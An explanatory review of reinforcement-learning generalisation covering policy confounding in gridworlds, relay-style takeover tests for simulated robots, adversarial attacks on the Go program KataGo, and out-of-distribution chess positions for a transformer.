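Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze to expose the habit. The ice makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that saw green now ends up on the lower path, where it has always headed for the purple goal. If it relies on location alone, it goes there again and gets −1. The ice changes the transition function, but an agent could have followed every resulting route in the original maze by walking across itself. Being on the lower path after a green signal is therefore an off-policy state of the original maze.

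Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates a policy using only episodes produced by the current policy. The agents learned the ordinary maze, but their average return was much lower on the version with ice. To find out why, the researchers switched the signal in the agent's memory from green to purple and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then lost that ability while its training score stayed high.

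The maze has other routes that are just as short, so the habit isn't inevitable. If the routes for green and purple share a cell, the agent can't infer the signal from its location in that cell and has to remember it.

### Markov for one policy only

Suau and colleagues describe what the agent retains by a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. In the maze, the full state is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A representation is Markov if, for every state s and every action a, it satisfies

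R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The equations mean that the retained variables predict the reward and the next retained variables as well as the full state does. The initial signal and the current location are enough for this, and both are needed, because dropping either would break one of the equations.

A representation is π-Markov if the equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail for other states or actions. For an agent with the two fixed routes, location alone is π-Markov from the second step onward.

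Proposition 1 of the paper states that for any policy and any minimal Markov representation, some π-Markov representation uses only variables from the minimal one, and in some cases fewer of them. The first part holds because equations that are true in all states are also true in the visited ones. The maze is an example of the second part. A more extreme example is a policy that always stays put, which gets the same reward at every step, so its representation can be empty.

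By Theorem 1, whenever the smaller representation omits something from the minimal one, the policy has confounded the smaller representation. The test for confounding compares what the agent observes along its own routes with what would happen after an intervention. An agent that reaches the green goal on its own routes always receives +1, but if an experimenter put it there regardless of the signal, it would receive +1 or −1. The proof is by contradiction. If interventions never made such a difference, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, including unvisited ones. It would then be fully Markov, which is impossible because the larger one is minimal.

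A π-Markov representation can also contain a variable irrelevant to the task. Suau and colleagues describe a gridworld where the agent sees its location and a clock. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the time alone determines where it is and what to do next. A policy that relies only on the clock is a memorised action sequence, so memorising action sequences in the deterministic Atari games is a special case of policy confounding.

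These results show that a reduced representation exists, but whether a network adopts it depends on the training.

### Two algorithms with different habits

Suau and colleagues used two more gridworlds. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. Its observations don't show whether it has the key. Training episodes always begin near the left end, so a trained agent always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the evaluation, it starts next to the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its column and row and normally stays in the top row. In the evaluation, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. Nothing is hidden in Diversion, so poor memory alone can't explain the problem.

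The researchers compared PPO with DQN, averaging over ten training runs. In all three environments, PPO's return in the modified version rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both the original and modified versions, and kept doing so long after its policy had settled.

The likely reason is that DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so earlier and more varied policies continue to influence the network. PPO, which is on-policy in the training-data sense, discards this older experience. When Suau and colleagues reduced DQN's buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, its return on the icy maze fell as well. Keeping some randomness in training also helped in several cases, though adding noise was not enough for PPO in Key2Door.

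### The advantage function

PPO's failure was puzzling because the algorithm normally uses a quantity that should counteract the habit. In *Breaking Habits* (2025), Suau attributes the failure to an implementation detail.

Algorithms of this kind adjust the probability of each sampled action in proportion to some measure of how good it was. One choice is the action value Q(s, a). Another is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)), where V is the average return over all states that look the same under Φ. Suau shows that the advantage equals

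A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where P is how often this state and action occur among those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average action value of the others. The more common the combination, the closer the first factor is to zero.

The effect is visible in Key2Door at the last cell before the door, for an agent that considers only its location. Under a random policy, the agent has the key on 83% of its visits there. Moving right then has an action value of 1, compared with 0 without the key. If training uses these raw values, each success reinforces moving right and each failure has no effect. If it uses advantages instead, the values are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so each failure counts strongly against moving right. When the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so the frequent successes hardly change the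 policy, while the rare failures have a large effect.

Subtracting V does not change the average update over unlimited samples, but it matters in real training because the batches are small and may contain only visits with the key.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both versions of all three gridworlds, while those trained on raw action values did poorly in the modified versions. Suau suggests that PPO failed in the earlier paper because most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the first factor's effect. When he restored the rescaling in Key2Door, the agents again failed in the modified version. This supports his explanation, but the new experiments don't exactly repeat the old ones because they also used a smaller step penalty of 0.01 and a higher learning rate.

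The agents trained on advantages also kept using several equally short routes through the T-Maze, so some of their robustness may come from never having narrowed their behaviour. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and says that using advantages does not guarantee a representation based on true causes.

### High scores in larger systems

Similar failures occur in much larger models, although their causes may differ. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The controllers succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with barely visible changes in where objects start. When the researchers moved the objects further, the success rates of two controllers, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero, and the arm often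 reached for the object's old position. When they removed the object, the arm still made the grasping movement.

These controllers learned by copying demonstrations, so policy confounding in the strict sense doesn't explain the collapse. Moving the objects also creates new start states, whereas the ice diverted an agent in the middle of an episode. In both cases, the agent relied on location in place of information the task required, and the standard score stayed high. The collapse isn't universal. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the controller π0.5 succeeded in 84.6% of attempts overall on LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven features, including lighting, camera angle and object layout.

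Reinforcement learning can also narrow the behaviour of language-model agents. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that in environments with unfamiliar states, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, training raised the success rate of the agent's most probable attempt but not the chance that at least one of several varied attempts would succeed.

### Is competence off the path worth its cost?

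An agent that never leaves its usual path may waste memory, computing power and data by learning to act well elsewhere. Suau and colleagues accept that habits can save these resources. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. They made simulated robots walk by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm, without using any information about the robot's state. With about a dozen adjustable parameters, this method performed comparably to PPO, which used 800 times as many on average, but it did not match the best scores of another learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

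On a real four-legged robot, the fixed rhythm reached 0.36 metres per second and SAC only 0.04, even though SAC had been faster in simulation. SAC's controller produced jerky commands that did not transfer to the real machine. The fixed rhythm used no sensors, so faulty ones could not affect it, but it performed worse when the researchers pushed the simulated robots at random.

Whether such a trade is sensible depends on how often something pushes the agent off its path and how much harm a mistake then does. In the T-Maze, going to the wrong goal earns 2 less reward than going to the right one. If the agent slipped once in a thousand episodes, the habit would lower its average reward by 0.002 per episode, as much as one wasted step in every 50 episodes. Few people would pay for a larger network to avoid that, but they might if the mistake could break an expensive robot.

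An agent doesn't always need a larger network to do well off its usual path. In the gridworlds, DQN did well in both versions with hidden layers the same size as those of the PPO agents that failed. On the Atari games, however, the evolved networks that had trained with random disturbances were more robust but scored lower in the deterministic versions than the evolved networks that had memorised those versions.

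The objection also assumes that the agent will stay on its path, which a high on-policy score is no evidence of. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and goes to the printer room only to make copies. When someone orders coffee while the corridor is blocked, the robot takes the longer route through the printer room and returns with a photocopy instead of coffee.

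## Off-policy states and taking over from another agent

An agent might leave its usual path because a corridor is blocked or because it takes over from someone else. For example, a self-driving system may receive control from a human driver mid-journey, at a speed and road position it would not have chosen. To find out how an agent copes in such cases, an evaluator needs off-policy states to put it in. Witty and colleagues point out that finding such states amounts to finding policies that differ from the tested agent's.

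### Ways to produce off-policy states

The simplest alternative policy is the agent's own with some random actions inserted. Witty and colleagues call their version of this k off-policy actions: the agent plays normally for n steps, takes k random actions and then resumes its own policy. The method needs no human player or second agent. On Amidar, they used nine values of n, from 100 to 900, and set k to 10 or 20.

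Random actions tend to cancel out, however. A player that moves left or right at random along a straight corridor is, after 20 moves, on average only 3.5 steps from where it started, and has an 18% chance of being back at that spot. The enemies will have moved, but the new state may still be close to the agent's usual path. Random actions can also end the episode before the test begins. If each action has a 5% chance of ending the episode, only 36% of attempts survive 20 actions, and the surviving states come mostly from the safer parts of the game.

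*Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a more controlled version for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software. The evaluator records a run by the tested agent, perturbs it to produce an error state, and checks that a specified target state is still reachable. Each agent's errors therefore branch off from its own behaviour. But different agents face different states, so one may score higher just because its states were easier.

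Sticky actions disturb the agent throughout the episode by randomly repeating its previous action. A repeat changes nothing when the agent would have chosen the same action anyway, as in most of a long corridor. The evaluator also can't choose when the agent leaves its path, and gets a single score that combines performance in familiar and unfamiliar states. If the agent trained with sticky actions, the states they lead to are part of its ordinary experience.

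With human starts, a person plays for a while and the agent continues from a recorded state, so the starting state doesn't depend on the agent's own path. For the Amidar tests, four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues picked 75 of the recorded action sequences that lasted more than 1,000 steps, and took nine states from each, the last at step 900. The minimum length guarantees that the player survived for at least 100 steps after each recorded state, though it may also favour cautious players. People may play for novelty or entertainment instead of reward, so they can reach states that no reward-seeking agent would. But their time is expensive, and some environments have no interface that a person could use.

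In an agent swap, another trained agent plays first. This is easier to scale up, but agents that learned from the same rewards by similar methods may behave alike. The five alternative agents in the Amidar tests were all deep Q-networks that differed in network size or in how their training episodes began. Witty and colleagues chose them because they believed their policies would differ enough, but they urge readers to question whether such policies really differ.

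### Checking that a state is new and still winnable

Even small differences between policies add up over a long run. If two agents in a deterministic game agree on 99% of their moves, and their disagreements occur at random, they have a 37% chance of making the same first 100 moves and about a 0.01% chance of making the same first 900. States from early in another agent's run are therefore the most likely to be on the tested agent's path.

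Two agents can also take different actions and later reach the same state, so comparing their moves isn't enough. A better check is to run the tested agent many times from its start states and see whether it ever visits the proposed test state. If the states are continuous, the evaluator has to decide how close counts as a visit.

The evaluator must also avoid states that are already lost. A robot that has tipped too far will fall however it moves its joints, but the simulator may not end the episode until its body is near the floor. If the tested agent takes over in between, its failure is not evidence of poor control. A successful continuation by any agent proves that a state was still winnable, but a failed one does not prove that it was lost, because a better agent might have succeeded.

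### Relay evaluation

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, turned the agent swap into a systematic test for simulated robots. The tested agent takes over in the middle of a successful run by a "stranger", an agent that trained independently of it. The researchers wanted to use only controllable states, which they define as follows. A state s is controllable if it occurs at step t of some run that has a high return and satisfies

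t ≤ T − L

where T is the length of the run and L is the number of steps the tested agent will have to complete. The inequality ensures that the run continued for at least L steps after s. In the main experiments a full run had 1,000 steps and L was 500, so all test states came from the first half of a full run. The definition does not specify what counts as a high return. In practice, the researchers generated 200 runs with each stranger and kept the 100 with the highest returns.

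They used four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: the two-legged Humanoid and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. They excluded a fifth robot, HalfCheetah, because its simulation continues after the robot falls over, so there is no standard way to identify a failure. For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, or 160 agents in all. The algorithms were SAC, PPO, twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and a version of PPO designed to withstand perturbed observations (SA-PPO for Humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the other robots).

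Lan and colleagues sampled five states from each of a stranger's 100 selected runs. Every other agent for the same robot then took over from each of these 500 states, and an attempt failed if the simulator ended the episode within 500 steps. When the tested agents and the strangers used the same algorithm, there were 90 pairings and therefore 45,000 attempts.

The table shows average failure rates in per cent. The third column is a control, in which the strangers restarted from their own states.

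| Robot | Strangers | Strangers' own failures | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.92 | 38.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 65.1 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 0.62 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 78.4 | 67.5 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.91 | 48.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 63.2 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 0.12 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 77.0 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 0.78 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 0.31 | 22.7 | 36.9 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
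| Walker2d | PPO | 0.00 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Walker2d | ATLA-PPO | 0.64 | 19.9 | 29.4 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.37 | 32.6 | 44.1 | 62.1 | 40.8 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 0.53 | 31.9 | 19.8 | 70.2 | 43.8 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.85 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 56.5 | 36.8 |
| Hopper | ATLA-PPO | 0.01 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| Ant | SAC | 0.63 | 2.70 | 8.98 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| Ant | TD3 | 1.11 | 2.90 | 10.0 | 3.98 | 4.25 |
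| Ant | PPO | 1.03 | 2.62 | 9.95 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| Ant | ATLA-PPO | 1.26 | 2.32 | 7.58 | 3.13 | 3.76 |

In Humanoid, PPO agents failed from 3.9% of their own states and 81.6% of other PPO agents' states. For SAC agents, the rates were 0.92% and 38.0%. The agents in each pair had the same algorithm, robot and reward, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. In Ant, no average failure rate exceeded 10.0%, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. Failure rates varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points for SAC agents on other SAC agents' states in Humanoid.

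These rates depend on the strangers as well as the tested agent. In Humanoid, every kind of agent, including other SA-PPO agents, failed most often when taking over from SA-PPO strangers. In a further experiment, Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC agents with randomly chosen settings and used the best ten as strangers. The ordinary SAC agents' failure rate in Humanoid then fell from 38.0% to 16.6%, but that of PPO agents fell only from 83.9% to 79.5%. The researchers suggest that some of the new strangers were worse runners, and that it is easier to take over from a slower robot. An evaluator who reports a relay failure rate should therefore say who the strangers were and how well they performed.

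The simulator's rule for ending an episode doesn't explain the failures. The researchers also let SAC agents continue past the point where the simulator would have stopped, and counted a failure only if the agent collected less than 500 reward in 500 steps. An SAC agent normally collects about 2,800. SAC agents still failed 30.6% of the time when they started from other SAC agents' states.

### Why the robots fell

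Most failures occurred soon after the takeover. Starting from other SAC agents' states in Humanoid, SAC agents failed to complete 100 steps 30.7% of the time and 500 steps 38.0% of the time. When they completed all 500, they earned almost as much reward as the other agents had.

Lan and colleagues watched the simulations and saw a possible reason. Each Humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, and the posture differed between agents. An agent that took over had to return the body to its own posture without falling. The researchers also plotted 5,000 states from each of six Humanoid agents with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a plane so that similar points lie close together. The six agents' states formed almost entirely separate groups, even when two agents used the same algorithm. This is some evidence that the strangers' policies differed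 from those of the tested agents, though a t-SNE map does not reliably show how far apart the groups are.

SAC agents kept running after 62% of takeovers from other SAC agents, in states quite unlike their own. A memorised sequence of movements could hardly achieve this. The researchers conclude that the agents may have memorised a small set of actions for a limited number of states, without learning general concepts such as balance. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that the SAC agents had learned to balance around one posture and could return to it from some others.

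A stranger's success proves only that the robot could have continued in the stranger's posture, not that it could have changed safely to another, so it doesn't by itself show that the test is fair. When the researchers trained SAC agents with self-trajectory augmentation, which starts some training runs from states the agent visited earlier, the failure rate fell to 5.8%. These agents still ran in a single posture of their own, so a safe change of posture must have been possible from most of the states.

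### Robustness to perturbed observations

SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO train an agent to keep working when someone slightly alters its observations, for example by adding small errors to the joint angles it receives. In relay evaluation, this training helped with some robots but not others. Starting from states that ordinary PPO agents had reached, agents trained this way failed less often than PPO agents in Humanoid (63.2% against 81.6%) and Hopper (36.8% against 56.5%). They failed slightly more often in Walker2d and about equally often in Ant.

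A perturbed observation leaves the latent state and the best action unchanged, so the agent does well if it ignores the perturbation. After a takeover, the body really is in a different posture, and the agent has to respond to a difference much larger than the perturbations in robust training. An agent can therefore learn to ignore small observation errors without ever practising recovery from an unfamiliar posture.

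### Relay tests since 2025

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar test in BabyAI, a simulated set of rooms in which an agent follows written instructions such as "Pickup a key". The researchers ran a pretrained policy 100 times to find out which rooms it could reach, then started an agent that had received further training at ten random positions in each of those rooms. This method provides varied starts easily, but some states in a reachable room may be unreachable. For example, if the pretrained policy had to unlock a door to enter a room, and the door is locked again when the tested agent starts there, it may be impossible for any policy to reach that state.

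*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) used a takeover to separate a language-model agent's ability to reach a promising state from its ability to finish the task from there. The study compared a model that had learned by imitating demonstrations with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The models worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a pencil on a shelf. One model acted until it was exactly two actions from success. Both models then received exact copies of that state and its history, and had two actions to finish the task.

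The researchers confirmed the distance by trying every sequence of one or two actions, so they knew that the task could still be completed from every test state. In rooms that did not occur in training, the imitating model reached such a state in 13.3% of its runs and the reinforcement-learning model in 82.5%. The reinforcement-learning model completed the task from 96.0% of its own states and 93.8% of the other model's, so taking over made almost no difference to its success rate.

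This is a much better result than in Humanoid, but the second figure represents only 15 successes in 16 attempts. The tested model also had to take only two actions, while a Humanoid robot had to stay upright for 500 steps. In rooms that did occur in training, the reinforcement-learning model finished from 79.6% of its own states but only 57.9% of the imitating model's. The imitating model also did worse there from its own states than from the reinforcement-learning model's, which suggests that its states were simply harder.

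In a second environment, the travel-planning test TravelPlanner, Liu and Qian had no exact check of this kind. They handed over the recorded work just before the first model's final step. The largest reinforcement-learning model succeeded in 58.9% of tasks when it continued its own work and 29.4% when it continued the imitating model's. It may have been less able to use another model's work, or that work may have lacked information the plan needed. The model taking over could still look things up, but it could make at most four more decisions.

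Takeovers also occur in training. In *VH-GPO* (2026), a teacher takes over after a language-model agent, the student, fails a task. Once the teacher has found a way to complete the task, the algorithm searches for the earliest point from which the student could take back control and succeed. It then reruns the student from that point to confirm the result, because the student's actions are partly random and a single success could be luck. A student with a 10% chance of success from each of ten states has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once if it tries each state once. Evaluators who search for states where an agent fails can likewise mistake a chance failure for a weakness, so they should also repeat the attempt before counting it as one.

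### Opponents that look for weaknesses

The strangers in relay evaluation pursue their own reward regardless of which agent takes over, so the states they reach don't depend on the tested agent's weaknesses. The failure rate therefore describes how the agent does on average when it takes over from such strangers. An opponent in a game, however, can deliberately steer towards states that the agent plays badly. If an agent fails from one in a million of the strangers' states, a test on 45,000 of them has only about a 4% chance of including such a failure, but an opponent that knows how to reach one of those states can cause the failure in every game.

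The best-known example comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search per move is measured in "visits". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo by a second program, the adversary, which trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then to surround and capture the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays at a superhuman level.

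The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026), but he said he could not be confident of doing so consistently. The former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately foolish play can now defeat the best programs, even when the programs receive a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is not a measured result, but the play he describes resembles the attack on KataGo.

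KataGo almost never reaches the ring positions in games against a copy of itself. Against the adversary they are on-policy, because KataGo makes half the moves that lead to them and no evaluator has to put it there. The positions are also winnable before KataGo's mistake, since even novice players can easily learn to defend against the attack.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from examples of these positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost 94.1% of its games to a May 2023 network playing without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put three defences to a harder test, using adversaries that trained against the defended programs.

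KataGo's developer created the first defense. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional network caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three defenses.

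| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
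| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. More search also helped, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. The ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. But the attacks still took relatively little computing power. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

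Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that differed in its size or in the stones inside it. A human would have found them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle the versions in its training data but not the ring in general. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that only ever faces an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning rarely gets to explore such positions.

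A fixed collection of adversarial positions therefore stops being a good test once a developer has trained on it. The same caution applies to a fixed set of opponents. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write programs for 12 games and ranked those programs against 1,920 archived human ones. The best combination of model and software came first in six games. The archived programs could not adapt to the new ones, so these results don't show how the winning programs would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

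Training a new adversary for every tested agent takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, presents a quicker alternative called MADRID, which searches directly for settings in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. An evaluator who finds a failure this way still has to establish whether play could ever lead to that setting. A trained adversary shows that it can, because it reaches the position through legal moves.

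## Meaningful states that never occur

Trained adversaries and stranger agents can only produce states that are reachable through play. An evaluator who edits states directly can also create unreachable ones, and can change one feature of a situation while leaving the rest alone. But editing can result in states where no action is better than another. For example, a screen of random dots has no better or worse moves, but a chessboard with eleven white knights does, even though neither can occur in play.

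### What makes an unreachable state a fair test

Witty and colleagues count only states for which the transition function T is defined, which rules out random pixels. This requirement is necessary but doesn't quite guarantee a useful test. The goal must also still apply, so that R assigns a reward to the outcome, and the agent must be able to lose something by choosing badly. In symbols, there must be at least two actions a and b with

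q⋆(s, a) > q⋆(s, b)

If every move in a chess position leads to the same forced loss, the position is legal but can't show whether an agent chooses well.

The rules of chess don't cover some positions. Players may not end a turn with their own king under attack, so Black's king can't be in check when it is White's turn. If an evaluator sets up such a position, White could capture the king, and the rules don't provide for that. If the evaluator removes White's king, the remaining pieces can still move, but Black can no longer win by checkmate. The board with eleven white knights has neither problem if both kings are present. No game can produce it, because White starts with two knights and eight pawns that could become knights, which makes ten at most. But each knight still moves in the usual way, and White still wins by checkmate.

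An evaluator can't use the simulator to determine whether a state is meaningful, because a program may return a next state for inputs its designers never considered. If someone placed the Amidar player between two tracks, the code might well move it somewhere, but that wouldn't show what a good player should have done.

### Changes to the image, the state and the rules

A program that reads a chessboard from a photograph could face three different changes:

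| Change | Latent state | Image | Rules | What a good player does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a few pixels | Same | New | Same | Plays the same move as before |
| Someone moves a rook | New | New | Same | Finds the best move on the new board |
| Captures now destroy neighbouring pieces | Same | Same | New | Finds the best move under the new rule, if it knows the rule |

Adversarial attacks on images alter pixels, while the interventions of Witty and colleagues resemble moving the rook. The exploding captures come from atomic chess, an existing variant of the game. Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* uses it to test whether language models apply a rule they have been told or fall back on ordinary chess. The board, pieces and notation stay the same, and the benchmark can select positions where ordinary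 chess habits conflict with the new rule. A network that receives only the board could pass such a test only by luck, because its input doesn't include which rules apply.

Witty and colleagues give a further reason for separating state changes from rule changes. After a state change, the agent may get back to familiar states, where its learned policy still works, but a rule change may make that policy wrong even on a familiar board.

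### An extra segment of track

The distinction is harder to apply to a feature that never varied in training. One of the Amidar interventions adds a vertical segment of track at a random place, so the player can cross what was a gap. The result could be a new state of the same game or a state of a different game.

The mathematics allows both descriptions. Let c be the layout of the track and T_c the transition function for that layout. If the evaluator treats the layout as fixed, an extra segment replaces one transition function with another, which is a rule change. But the evaluator can also include the layout in the state and define

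T((s, c), a, (s′, c)) = T_c(s, a, s′)

This single function covers every layout, so the extra segment is only a new state. The same method works for any rule change. Ordinary and atomic chess become one game if the state includes a switch that determines whether captures explode. Requiring T to cover the state therefore can't settle the question, because the evaluator chooses what T covers.

It helps to ask whether the agent can observe the change and whether it could have learned in training what the change means. The new segment appears on the screen, and the agent trained on a board with 88 others, so it had plenty of evidence that the player can walk wherever there is track. A network that sees only the chess board can't observe the switch for exploding captures, and it couldn't learn from ordinary chess what the switch does.

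If an experimenter fills in an existing segment, the agent may later reach a board it knows, because it would have filled that segment eventually. But an extra segment remains throughout the episode, so no later board exactly matches one from training. Witty and colleagues nevertheless group adding a segment with their other state changes. This is reasonable for testing the claim that the agent can play on tracks of this kind, but a failure would not contradict the narrower claim that it can play on the original track. A high score is also ambiguous, since an agent could ignore the extra segment and still earn rewards on the other 88. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so the extra segment does not affect their behaviour, though it could if they chose their route from the track around them.

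### Four kinds of unfamiliar chess position

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on ordinary chess and tested it on positions missing from its training data. The network is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its design and data come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), in which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the boards from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They labelled each board with Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches through possible continuations, giving it 50 milliseconds for every legal move. Mészáros and colleagues trained their network to predict Stockfish's highest-rated move without searching.

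The network receives a line of text that specifies the pieces, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain. It then picks the most probable of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing stops it from picking an illegal one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random pick would be legal about 1.5% of the time. The network is a middling player, with a rating of 1493 in fast games on Lichess, mostly against other programs. The best network of Ruoss and colleagues, which estimates the value of every move, reached 2299 against programs.

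Some of the unfamiliar positions occur in ordinary games. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, so a player can end up with surplus pieces, such as a third queen, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions are unfamiliar to the network only because Mészáros and colleagues removed all of them from its training data, about 2.5 million boards out of 528 million. Some are on-policy for the network, as they made up 0.29% of the boards on which it had to move in its own tournament games of ordinary chess. The boards just before a pawn's promotion could stay in the data, so the network could learn to promote pawns but had no examples of play with a surplus queen.

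Ordinary chess, by contrast, can produce almost none of the starting positions of Chess960. In this variant, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both players, with the king between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours. Until a pawn moves in ordinary chess, the king, queen and bishops can't move, and a rook can move only to the square that the neighbouring knight has left. Apart from the standard arrangement, an ordinary game can therefore produce only 3 of the 960, and by then the players have lost the right to castle with the rooks they moved. The researchers also sampled 1,000 boards from a wider set of starting arrangements without the restrictions on kings and bishops.

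Each board in a third set contains the two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights. Of the 39 possible combinations of rooks and knights, 18 would require White to promote more than its eight pawns. The other 21 could in principle occur in a very strange game, so the set mixes unreachable boards with others that may be reachable.

Horde, another variant, also changes the objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. White still has to checkmate Black, so for White the main difference from standard chess is the unreachable starting position. Black's reward function is different, and the network's input doesn't include the new goal.

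### Legal moves and good moves

The table shows the percentage of the network's moves that were legal, and the percentage that were Stockfish's first choice or among its top few. The puzzles are Lichess positions with a known solution, and the unfamiliar ones contain surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops.

| Boards | Legal | First choice | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
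| Ordinary test set | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Surplus pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 88.8 |
| Wider set of starts | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 | 66.0 | 84.6 |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 13.8 |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move clearly carries over to new boards. Its few illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles all involved the same subtle mistake of moving a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. It made this mistake on only 4 of the 342 boards that had a pinned piece.

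The other columns are harder to interpret because they depend on how many good moves there are. If Stockfish and a perfect player each pick at random from m equally good moves, they agree with probability 1/m, so a perfect player scores 100% where there is one good move and 25% where there are four. Lichess selects its puzzles so that every move except the solution is considerably worse, so they give the fairest comparison here. The network found Stockfish's move in 70.5% of the familiar puzzles and 67.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a difference this small could easily be chance. For the complete solution, usually three or four moves, the rates were 58.8% and 54.7%.

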